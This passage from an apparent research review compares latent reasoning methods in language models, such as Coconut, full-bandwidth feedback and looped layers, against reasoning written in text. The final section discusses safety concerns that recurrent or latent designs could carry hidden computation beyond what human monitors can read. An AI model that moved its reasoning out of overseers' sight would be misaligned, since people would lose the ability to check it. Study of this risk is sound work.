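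The discrete model's channel is also not especially narrow. A value between 0 and 22 takes about 4.5 bits, so a graph of 128 variables can return about 580 bits to the first layer after each run, as much as 35 ordinary tokens. The benefit therefore came from using a fixed set of symbols rather than from severely limiting how much information is sent.

Altabaa and colleagues examined how a two-layer discrete model does the arithmetic. The first layer copies the names of the variables in an equation, the second uses those names to look up the variables' values elsewhere in the problem, and the last part of the block adds the values. Lookup by name works for a graph of any size, which fits the claim that reusable symbols help with new combinations.

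The benefit of error correction is harder to judge. Training with error correction made no significant difference to models with two layers per block but helped those with four, presumably because a model needs extra computation to check old values and compute new ones. But the best of several two-layer models trained without it solved 99.98% of the larger problems, so error correction may mainly make good results more reliable. Altabaa and colleagues didn't try it on the continuous model, so its benefits may not depend on discretization.

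This experiment is good evidence that discretization can help without natural language, since even the text model wrote only variable names, numbers and operations. But the researchers designed the slots by hand to match the task exactly. For most real problems, nobody knows in advance which symbols a model needs, and a poorly chosen set could discard something important.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a way to learn such a list. The method renders written solutions as images, compresses the images into visual features, and builds a codebook of discrete latent tokens from those features. Although the tokens aren't words, they derive from human-readable solutions.

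### Chains longer than those in training

Other tests on longer problems give mixed results, and ordinary text did worst in several of them. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) used two tasks in everyday language. In one, the model tracks whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips, and in the other, it tracks several variables whose values depend on each other.

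In the Thinking States method, a model reasons while it reads. After every few tokens of the question, a small added layer can write a short thought in words, such as "tails". Another small network compresses the thought into vectors, which are added to the embeddings of the next few tokens, so the main model never reads the thought as text.

They trained a model with half a billion parameters on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 operations until it made no mistakes at those lengths. The table shows accuracy on sequences from the training limit up to 100 operations:

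| Longest training sequence | Coin, text | Coin, Thinking States | Variables, text | Variables, Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 98% | 7% | 34% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% | 35% | 87% |
| 40 | 64% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the coin task, so the text model's 12% suggests that it often failed to reach a valid answer. Thinking States has an advantage because it produces each thought at the point in the question where it is needed, whereas a text model has to keep finding its place in the question as its transcript grows. These results support passing thoughts through words, but not writing them into a long transcript. They are less relevant to continuous thoughts because Amos and colleagues did not include Coconut in this test.

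*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) attributes the trouble with long transcripts to text positions the model never saw in training and to attention that has adapted to shorter text. The paper proposes that errors grow with the gap between training and test length. How fast they grow depends on the model's design, especially how it represents positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence on longer problems as mixed.

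In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that continuous thoughts did best on a version of the graph puzzle ProsQA. They trained four-layer models from scratch on puzzles whose correct destination was three to six steps away, then tested them on puzzles where it was seven to twelve steps away. The text model learned to write the shortest path. Two latent models each produced six continuous thoughts and learned only from the final answer. One could still see the question while answering, and the other could see only its six thoughts.

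All three did well at the training lengths. On longer paths, the latent models did best and the text model did worst, behind even a model that answered immediately. The latent model that could no longer see the question did slightly better than the other latent model. This fits the claim that a narrow channel removes irrelevant detail, but the channel here was continuous, and each thought had 256 numbers.

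Cheng and Zhang traced the text model's failure to its reliance on a pattern in the training graphs, where the right first step tended to have fewer incoming links and more outgoing links than the wrong one. When they changed the links but kept the correct path, the text model often chose the wrong first step and then the wrong answer. The latent models were much less affected.

They also checked that the model used its six thoughts to reach the answer. They took pairs of graphs that differed in one place and had opposite answers, and moved a thought from one run to the other. In the model that saw only its thoughts, when the graphs differed close to the start of the path, moving a thought affected the answer from an early thought onwards. When they differed further along, only moving later thoughts had an effect. One would expect this if each thought extended a search outward from the start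 by more than one step.

The comparison is not entirely fair to text. The text model was trained only on shortest paths, so it never learned to explore a branch, reach a dead end and go back. It also had to write longer solutions than any it had trained on, while the latent models always used six thoughts. The longer graphs came from a different generator, so the test measured dependence on misleading clues as well as length. Cheng and Zhang caution that their findings may not hold for large pretrained models.

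Large pretrained models can follow long chains in text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of simple implications between random symbols, such as "A implies B, B implies C". Most were perfect or nearly perfect up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, only some of the reasoning models declined, one to 95% and another to 85%. But the task may be too easy to test text reasoning well, because five models that mostly give short, direct answers were also perfect at 128 steps.

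A test of matrix multiplication produced the opposite result from Cheng and Zhang's. In *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, Llama-3.2-1B reasoning in text multiplied three small matrices correctly 97.2% of the time and four matrices 60.5% of the time. Coconut and CODI, which use continuous thoughts, scored 5.7% and 23.5% on three matrices, and both scored 0% on four. The researchers apparently trained a separate model for each length, so the test measures performance on harder problems but doesn't show whether the methods generalize to problems longer than those in training. They attribute the low scores to weak training signals for the intermediate steps rather than to the vectors themselves.

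*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that, even at the trained length, models sometimes reach a correct answer partway through their latent steps and then lose it if they continue. Choosing when to stop for each problem improved accuracy on several arithmetic benchmarks with Coconut, CODI and a related method.

In these experiments, generalization depended more on how researchers trained the models than on whether the models' thoughts were words or vectors. The latent models that handled larger problems either received the correct intermediate results, as in Altabaa's and Amos's work, or could not easily answer without their thoughts, as in Cheng and Zhang's best model.

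### Staying close to human writing

A pretrained model has been trained on an enormous number of written arguments, proofs and worked solutions. When it reasons in text, every step resembles something in its training data, and the patterns it learned still apply. A hidden state fed back to the first layer is a kind of input that did not occur in pretraining. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) describes methods that use such inputs as operating outside the model's "pretrained input geometry", and instead trains latent steps to approximate paths through text.

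Researchers can also use text to train continuous thoughts, which is the best objection to the claim that latent reasoning lacks a corpus. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* introduces C-MTP, in which each latent step predicts several tokens of a written solution and combines their embeddings into the next input. The existing corpus then provides a target for every latent step. Thinking States also learns from written steps. It scored 42.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 32.7% for Coconut, but ordinary text reasoning scored 60.5%.

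Converting text reasoning into vectors may lose some information. The matrix experiments included school mathematics problems with two to five written solutions each. Training on all the solutions raised Llama's accuracy with text reasoning from 36.2% to 40.3%, while Coconut fell from 18.6% to 16.1% and CODI stayed at about 24%. The researchers suggest that a model trained to match one vector to several solutions learns an average that matches none of them. A text model can assign a probability to each solution and then pick one. If this explanation is right, the problem lies in training a deterministic vector to imitate text, and a latent method that can represent several distinct solutions might avoid it.

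Imitating human steps also has a drawback. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) argues that a model trained on every written token learns to copy the steps in its examples rather than to reach the correct answer. The text model in Cheng and Zhang's experiment may have had this problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, makes both text and latent reasoning less dependent on human examples, but a text model still starts with much better reasoning patterns than a latent one.

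*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that useful models have to produce essays, emails and code, whatever form their reasoning takes. A private code brings little benefit if the model's internal concepts are close to human ones, and the model has to translate if they are very different. This argument is weaker for long problems with short answers, since the model could do thousands of steps in its own code and translate only the last one.

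The objection that words are "mouth noises" has some force, because human vocabularies reflect what people need to tell each other and how fast they can speak and listen. Nothing suggests that words are also the best units for calculation inside a machine. Altabaa's model did well with codes that fit its task but would be poor for conversation. However, the best code for a model trained from scratch may be a bad choice for one that has already learned from trillions of words.

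### Rereading and revising

One commenter on the same essay argues that a readable chain of thought helps the model as well as the people monitoring it. A model can review its solution to find mistakes or a faster way to reach the answer. Developers could have it insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here", continue from that point, and train on the revised solution if the result improves. This would give the model more specific feedback than a signal that its final answer was wrong.

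The essay's author replied that latent reasoners might eventually learn to examine their own thoughts too, though this could be much harder than rereading text. Altabaa's error-correcting model already does a simple version of this, finding a wrong value in its own latent state and replacing it without writing any text. It needs a state that it can compare with the original equations, whether or not a person could read that state.

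*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* argues that vectors may make revision easier, because later steps can give an uncertain result more or less weight. This works only if the vector still contains the correct alternative. Otherwise, the model has to go back to the question or an earlier step, which is easier in text.

English has a practical advantage because human writing contains many examples of people checking their work and changing their minds. A model that reasons in a private code would have to learn to do this mostly from its own attempts. This advantage comes from the training data, so it could shrink as models generate more of that data themselves.

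### The comparison with people

Human thought offers some support to both sides. Albert Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, which relied on signs and images that he could combine at will. Some people report having no inner voice at all. The Aether essay also cites a 2015 study that found no correlation between impaired inner speech and attention or executive function. However, the study had only 11 patients and measured inner speech with a silent rhyming test.

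On the other hand, most people think partly in words and find it useful to write down a long calculation. Many cognitive scientists believe in a "language of thought", in which the mind builds complex thoughts from reusable parts, and Elmoznino and colleagues cite neuroscience research supporting this idea. But even if the theory is right, it supports thinking in structured symbols more than thinking in words, because the language of thought isn't English or any other spoken language.

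### Discreteness, language and training data

The main argument for discreteness is that discrete symbols can be reused. Altabaa's results show that rounding latent states to entries in a fixed list can help a model solve much larger problems, and Liu's show that rounding can help modules communicate when conditions change. Neither result required natural language. The argument that a bottleneck drops irrelevant detail gives weaker support for discreteness, because Cheng and Zhang got a similar benefit from a continuous bottleneck, and Liu's narrowest channel was not the best.

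People can read natural language, an advantage that a private code can't match. But the argument that reasoning in text improves generalization depends almost entirely on today's training data. Models have learned from human writing how to break problems into steps and check them. There would be less reason for a model trained mostly on its own successful attempts to keep using words.

The need to inspect and revise reasoning partly favors discrete symbols, because they are easier to check and replace than parts of a vector. It favors English in particular only because models have seen so many people correct themselves in English.

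These experiments therefore support a weaker form of Premise 4. Models can learn latent procedures that work on larger problems than those they trained on, but a wide channel alone doesn't produce them. The most successful example sent hundreds of bits back to the first layer and rounded all of them to symbols.

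## What happened when the channel was widened

If the bandwidth argument is right, a model should reason better when it gets its hidden state back, either alongside a token or in place of one. Experiments since 2024 partly support this. Models that keep the token and add the hidden state outperform ordinary models, but by about as much as a moderate amount of extra training would achieve. Models that replace written steps with vectors have mostly done worse than models that reason in text, except on a few puzzles.

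### Coconut and its curriculum

Hao and colleagues built Coconut, which reasons in continuous thoughts instead of text, on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that was already old in 2024. Coconut solved 34.1% of the school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for a version that reasoned in text and 16.5% for one that had to answer immediately. On the graph puzzle ProsQA, Coconut did better than the text version, solving 97.0% compared with 77.5%. It also took fewer steps on GSM8K, using about 8 per problem while the text version wrote 25 tokens.

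Even this result required a staged curriculum. GPT-2 first learned to write complete solutions. In each later stage, Hao and colleagues replaced the next written step, starting with the first, with continuous thoughts (two per step on GSM8K). By the last stage, only the answer remained in words. They trained the model only to predict the remaining text and never specified what a thought should contain.

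When Hao and colleagues skipped straight to the last training stage, accuracy fell to 14.4% on GSM8K, below that of the version that answered immediately, and to 76.1% on ProsQA. The channel was just as wide, but the model didn't learn to use it from final answers alone.

The curriculum also accounts for most of the success on ProsQA. GPT-2 trained with the same stages but no continuous thoughts still scored 95.5%, which agrees with the later causal tests. On GSM8K, it scored 21.6% without continuous thoughts. Including them added about 12 percentage points, but accuracy remained below that of text reasoning.

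### Why feeding a vector back slows training

An ordinary transformer learns from every position of a training passage at once, but one with feedback can't start on a position until it has the hidden state from the previous one.

For a passage of 8,192 tokens, exact training would therefore take 8,192 forward passes in a row instead of one, each using only a small part of the hardware's capacity. Correcting an error near the end would also require tracing its causes back through the whole chain. Recurrent networks had the same problem, which is one of the main reasons transformers replaced them.

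Coconut needed seven sequential forward passes to train on a problem with six latent thoughts. That is tolerable for fine-tuning on short problems, but not for pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens.

The problem exists only in training. A model that is writing has to produce its tokens one at a time anyway, so by the time it starts on a new token, the previous hidden state is ready. Wang and colleagues therefore train with an approximation that keeps the parallelism:

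1. Run an ordinary pass over the passage and save the top-layer state at every position.
2. Move each state one position to the right, combine it with the embedding there, and run the whole passage again in parallel.
3. Repeat with the new states for as many passes as the budget allows.

After *k* passes, the first *k* positions are exactly right and later ones are approximate. The model makes predictions on every pass, and training minimizes

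loss on pass 1 + average loss on passes 2 to *K*

The first term keeps the model usable without feedback. Each additional pass takes about as long as the first. On Wang and colleagues' hardware, a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass and 1.13 seconds with three.

Another experiment prevented prediction errors on a later pass from changing how the earlier pass wrote its hidden state. Feedback then helped much less. So a good part of the benefit comes from the model learning to write states that are useful to later passes, which ordinary training doesn't encourage.

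### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, is the most thorough test of latent feedback on written reasoning. It has a billion parameters, 24 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. The input to the first layer is

*u*ₜ = (*W*ᴴ *h*ₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ *e*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ₋₁ and *e*ₜ are again the previous top-layer state and the embedding of the token just written, *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices, σ produces the gate's values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Wang and colleagues chose this gate over simple addition because they worried that a model could learn to ignore an added state and go on using the token alone. In a smaller test, they found no sign that addition caused this problem.

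The researchers use passes with feedback only in the last quarter of training. In these passes, they leave an opening stretch of random length without feedback. This prepares the model for ordinary use, where it reads the user's prompt in one pass without feedback and begins feeding states back when it starts to write.

The finished model can run in three modes. In "standard" mode, feedback is off. In "soft" mode, the model processes the prompt normally and uses feedback while generating text. In "fused" mode, it also processes the prompt a second time, using the hidden states from the first pass. Soft mode generates text only 2.3% more slowly than standard mode, and fused mode doubles the work of processing the prompt.

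The table shows scores after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. The full-bandwidth model was trained on 400 billion tokens, as was one of the ordinary models; the other was trained on a trillion. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, scored on one attempt. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored on whether at least one of three attempts works.

| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Ordinary, 1T tokens | Standard mode | Soft mode | Fused mode |
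|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| Average | 50.0% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 51.9% | 53.3% |

With feedback off, the model is about as good as an ordinary one trained on the same text. Turning feedback on during generation adds two points on average, with the same weights and almost the same compute per token. This is good evidence that the model benefits from the hidden state that is fed back.

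At 200 billion tokens, the average score rises from 45.3% for the ordinary model to 49.6% for the full-bandwidth model in soft mode. But the full-bandwidth model already scores 47.3% with feedback off, so nearly half the gain comes from its different training. On separate tests of instruction following and writing, Wang and colleagues found little difference among the models.

MATH-500 was an exception before instruction tuning, because feedback did not consistently help the base models, especially those trained on more text. This is a problem for the bandwidth argument, since MATH-500 is the harder of the two mathematics tests and has the longest solutions of the four tests. After tuning, the best feedback mode beat the ordinary model at every training budget, but not every mode did. A second 400-billion-token model, trained with fewer feedback passes, scored 45.4% in soft mode, one point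 below the ordinary model. That is a difference of five answers out of 500, so neither the exception before tuning nor its disappearance afterward is very certain.

### Shorter reasoning, for a while

If a hidden state can hold intermediate results, the model should need to write fewer of them down. Consistent with this, the base models often wrote shorter solutions in soft mode than in standard mode when given MATH-500 problems without worked examples.

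The effect weakened when the prompt included worked examples, and again after instruction tuning. In the main tests of the base model, MATH-500 solutions averaged 607 tokens with feedback and 620 without, a difference of 2%. HumanEval programs were slightly longer with feedback.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples are responsible. Models or people without latent feedback wrote them and spelled out every step, so a model that imitates them learns to do the same even when it doesn't need to. Training on the model's own solutions might preserve the shorter style, but they haven't tried it. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that the experiment doesn't compare the model with one made larger in the usual way. Better models often write shorter solutions because they make fewer mistakes, so brevity alone doesn't show that reasoning has moved into the hidden state.

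### Equal tokens and equal compute

The comparisons so far hold the amount of training text fixed but not the amount of computation, because the full-bandwidth model goes over some of the text two or three times. The 400-billion-token model in the table used as much pretraining compute as an ordinary model would on 600 billion tokens. The version with fewer passes used the equivalent of 512 billion, and the 200-billion-token model used the equivalent of 256 billion.

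Wang and colleagues did not train ordinary models at exactly those budgets, but interpolating between the models they did train gives a rough estimate of the gains. The estimate assumes that the average score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and it counts the three passes that the full-bandwidth models also made during the later training stages. By this estimate, soft mode adds about 1.8 points at 200 billion tokens and 0.3 to 0.7 points at 400 billion. Fused mode adds 1.6 to 2.3 points, with extra computation on every prompt.

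Most of the soft-mode advantage at 400 billion tokens disappears at equal compute, although some of it may be real. The trillion-token model trained with batches four times as large, which may have affected its score. Differences of less than a point could easily be chance, since HumanEval has only 164 problems.

The relevant comparison depends on whether a developer is short of good text or hardware. A developer short of text but with spare hardware should care about the gain per token. One with a fixed hardware budget could instead use the compute for the extra passes to train on more text or train a larger model. But a larger model also needs more compute every time someone uses it, whereas latent feedback adds little.

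That last advantage doesn't extend to the many systems that speed up writing by having the model predict several tokens at once. The current version of latent feedback isn't compatible with this method, because each token depends on the previous token's hidden state. A developer that gave up the method to use latent feedback would slow the system by much more than 2.3%.

Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning. Developers often train a model on solutions that an earlier copy of it wrote, which requires calculating how likely the current model is to write each token. An ordinary model can do this for the whole solution in one pass. A model with feedback has to recreate its hidden states one after another to get the exact probabilities. Two or three parallel passes give a close approximation, but Wang and colleagues have not yet used it to train a reasoning model.

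### Reading more than the top layer

In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues tested latent feedback on a different kind of model. Their mixture-of-experts models have between 1.6 and 4.0 billion parameters, of which each token uses only 61 to 162 million, not counting embeddings. Their design, Attention Latent Feedback, changes what enters both parts, or sublayers, of each layer: the one that does the attention and the one that processes each position separately. The input to every sublayer becomes

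(1 − ρ) · usual input + ρ · mixture of the previous position's outputs

The mixture includes outputs from the same depth and above. The model learns their weights and the share ρ, which starts at 1%. It also adds the previous top-layer state to the token embedding.

Xiong and colleagues measured loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Across three model sizes, their method lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 nats. A reduction of 0.024 typically raises the correct token's probability by about 2.4%, for example from 40% to 41%. The full-bandwidth design, which they trained in the same way for comparison, lowered the loss by 0.013 to 0.014 nats.

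On 17 tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and arithmetic, the largest model's average rose from 45.1% to 46.3% with the full-bandwidth design and to 47.0% with the paper's own design. Arithmetic improved by 3.1 points, reading by 2.6 and factual knowledge by 0.8. A supporter of the bandwidth argument would expect roughly this pattern, since recalling a fact takes few steps. But the tests only involved short answers, so they don't show whether the method helps with long chains of reasoning.

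For the smallest model, an ordinary transformer needed 1.38 times as many training tokens to match Attention Latent Feedback. But the second pass over the last quarter of the text raised training compute by a factor of 1.25, so the advantage at equal compute was only about 1.10 (1.38 / 1.25). The full-bandwidth design saved fewer tokens, with a factor of 1.18. If it needed a similar amount of extra compute, training the ordinary model for longer would have matched it with slightly less compute.

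Even the factor of 1.10 applies only if the model's size stays the same. When Xiong and colleagues let the ordinary model grow along with its training text, it was about as efficient as theirs. They agree with *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* that feedback is mainly useful when text or model size is limited.

They also confirmed their suspicion that the top layer is not the best one to feed back. They tested this with a simpler design that adds one state to the next embedding, changing only which layer the state came from. The best source was the seventh of eight layers in one model and the eighth of ten in the other. Using it instead of the top layer lowered the loss by a further 0.004 nats. The difference is small and based on one run per layer, but it appeared at both model sizes. Very early layers were clearly worse.

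When each sublayer learned which outputs to read, it mostly read those from its own depth and slightly above. Replacing the learned choice with a plain average of the four nearest outputs kept 89% to 94% of the benefit. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from getting the results of the model's most recent work one or two layers earlier. In the more ambitious scenario described in *AI 2027*, finished thoughts return from the top of the stack to the bottom.

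Other designs also use middle layers. The Latent Recurrent Transformer, from May 2026, gives each layer a memory taken from one chosen depth at the previous position. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers tested it only on scoring existing text, not on writing solutions. T²MLR has results on synthetic puzzles and on GSM8K after training on mathematics. Wang and colleagues see no clear reason for any of these designs to beat the others, and nobody has compared them all at scale.

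### What a thousandfold increase bought

The full-bandwidth transformer closely matches the comparison in *AI 2027*. With a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, while the hidden state takes up 24,576 bits at 16 bits per number, about 1,480 times as much. The table compares this design's results with those of the others. The full-bandwidth results are for the model trained on 400 billion tokens with 1.5 times the usual compute.

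| Design | Parameters | What returns | Token kept? | Other changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 124 million | Top-layer state | No | Fewer steps than text, staged training | GSM8K: 34.1%, text 42.9%; ProsQA: 97.0%, text 77.5% |
| Full-bandwidth, soft mode | 1 billion | Top-layer state | Yes | 1.5 times the pretraining compute | Average of four tests: 51.9%, ordinary 50.0% |
| Full-bandwidth, fused mode | 1 billion | Top-layer state | Yes | As above, and the prompt passes through the layers twice | Same tests: 53.3%, ordinary 50.0% |
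| Attention Latent Feedback | 4.0 billion, 162 million active | Outputs at each reader's depth and above, plus the top-layer state | Yes | About 1.25 times the training compute | Average of 17 tests: 47.0%, ordinary 45.1% |

None of these gains is close to proportional to the increase in capacity. Attention Latent Feedback improves prediction by about 0.035 bits per token. This is less surprising given that feedback only saves the model some recomputation, and on most tokens there is little to save.

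All four rows also change something besides the width of the channel. A direct test would train otherwise identical models whose feedback could use, say, 8, 64 or 512 dimensions, or 1, 4 or 16 bits per number, and see where performance stopped improving. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for latent feedback. Wang and colleagues did check whether their model had narrowed the channel by itself, and found that the matrix that transforms the returning state kept 1,530 of its 1,536 dimensions. Nearly all of them can therefore get through, but this doesn't show that the model needs them all.

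Xiong and colleagues' experiments on their smallest model come closest to a test of width. Here are the reductions in loss compared with the same ordinary transformer:

| What a new position can read from the previous one, besides the token and cache | Vectors available | Reduction in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but with better connections between layers at the same position | 0 | 0.0153 |
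| Top-layer state, through the full-bandwidth gate | 1 | 0.0130 |
| Top-layer state, at every sublayer | 1 | 0.0163 |
| Top-layer state, added to the embedding | 1 | 0.0189 |
| State after the sixth of eight layers, added to the embedding | 1 | 0.0233 |
| All outputs at the reader's depth and above | Up to 16 | 0.0224 |
| The same, plus the top-layer state added to the embedding | Up to 17 | 0.0244 |

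With one vector of 768 numbers, the benefit ranges from 0.0130 to 0.0233, depending on where the vector comes from and how it enters the next pass. Making up to 17 vectors available adds only 0.0011 to the largest of these benefits. So on this measure, the content of the feedback and how the model receives it matter much more than its nominal width.

The first row uses a method called attention residuals, which lets each layer select which earlier layers to read at its own position instead of receiving their sum. It passes nothing extra between positions, yet it improved the model more than the full-bandwidth gate did. Some of the benefit of feedback may therefore come from better access to useful layers, which a model can get in other ways. On a model that already had attention residuals, adding the top-layer state to the embedding helped only about 60% as much as it did on a model without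 them. Feedback to every sublayer helped almost exactly as much on both, so it provides something beyond better access to layers within a position.

These differences are small and mostly come from single runs, and Xiong and colleagues picked the sixth layer after seeing which layers the model read from most. The models are also trained to predict ordinary text, most of which requires no long calculation. A channel that made a big difference to the hardest 1% of tokens would barely change the average across all tokens.

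Nobody has yet trained these models to build up a result in their hidden state over hundreds of tokens, which is what the bandwidth argument is about. With three parallel passes, training directly covers only two consecutive steps of feedback, so a model has little chance to discover such a procedure. Reinforcement learning on long problems might teach it one, because the model would generate whole solutions with the feedback running and be rewarded when they worked. Ordinary models also wrote fairly short and ineffective chains of thought before developers trained them with reinforcement learning.

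Wang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more from a wider channel, because the top layers of a deeper model hold the results of more computation. But a deeper model also has more layers in which to redo that computation, so it could benefit less. Xiong and colleagues' gains shrank slightly as the models grew, from 0.0244 to 0.0218 nats, but three model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

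### What the largest models use

ByteDance has publicly described a latent-feedback design called Recycler, which adds a transformed copy of the top-layer state to the next token's embedding, as in the fourth row of the table above. In a speech published in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), Zhu Wenjia, who works on training ByteDance's large models, said the company developed Recycler at the end of 2025 to reduce the information lost when a model reasons in natural-language tokens. He also expects future models to do more of their thinking in latent space, and their written reasoning to become harder to read. The speech includes no scores for Recycler and doesn't link it to a particular product.

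The large models with published designs mostly use repeated layers. Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced an early example, ByteDance's Ouro models, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The 2.6-billion-parameter version runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third run helped too little to justify the extra computation.

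Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for each token. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the model has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token goes through the equivalent of 48 layers. The company also built a research version with an adjustable number of runs and tested it without written reasoning. Going from one run to three raised its time horizon, usually defined as the time a person would need for the hardest tasks a model gets right about half the time, from 16 to 37 seconds. On a test of sequential logic, the model kept improving up to ten runs, although it had trained with at most five. Its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable.

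GLM-5.4, the flagship model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in November 2026, is a larger example. Inc. Russia reported that Z.ai further trained an existing model so that 28 of its layers run twice. Mathematics, science and long documents improved most. On some tests the model used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens, which the company attributes to calculations moving from the text into the repeated layers.

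These results show that more computation between tokens can replace some written reasoning. They are weak evidence about bandwidth, since looping doesn't widen the channel between positions. The distinction between added computation and added bandwidth could become less clear if early layers could read cached results from later loops, because those results would then return to the bottom of the stack. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between both runs to save memory, but the model got worse.

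Looping also takes extra compute. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, that controlled for this by comparing looped and ordinary models with about the same number of parameters, compute per token and cache size. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. This saving is useful and similar in size to the 1.10 advantage of Attention Latent Feedback, but far below the 50% to 90% sometimes reported in the news for looped models.

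The most closely watched case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Days before its release in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for repeated layers. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that safety researchers were alarmed. Many worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

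Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn also reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably repeats some layers, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. He attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

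The essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026) asks whether this is the recurrence that *AI 2027* warned about, and going by the public descriptions, it isn't quite. In *AI 2027*, the model passes its internal state from one step to the next, so hidden reasoning can continue for as long as the model keeps writing. A model that repeats some layers before each token has to stop and choose a token after a fixed amount of computation. Sheffield and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard a scaled-up full-bandwidth transformer as especially concerning because it could carry hidden computation through its entire context, and they contrast it with even heavily scaled versions of today's text-reasoning models.
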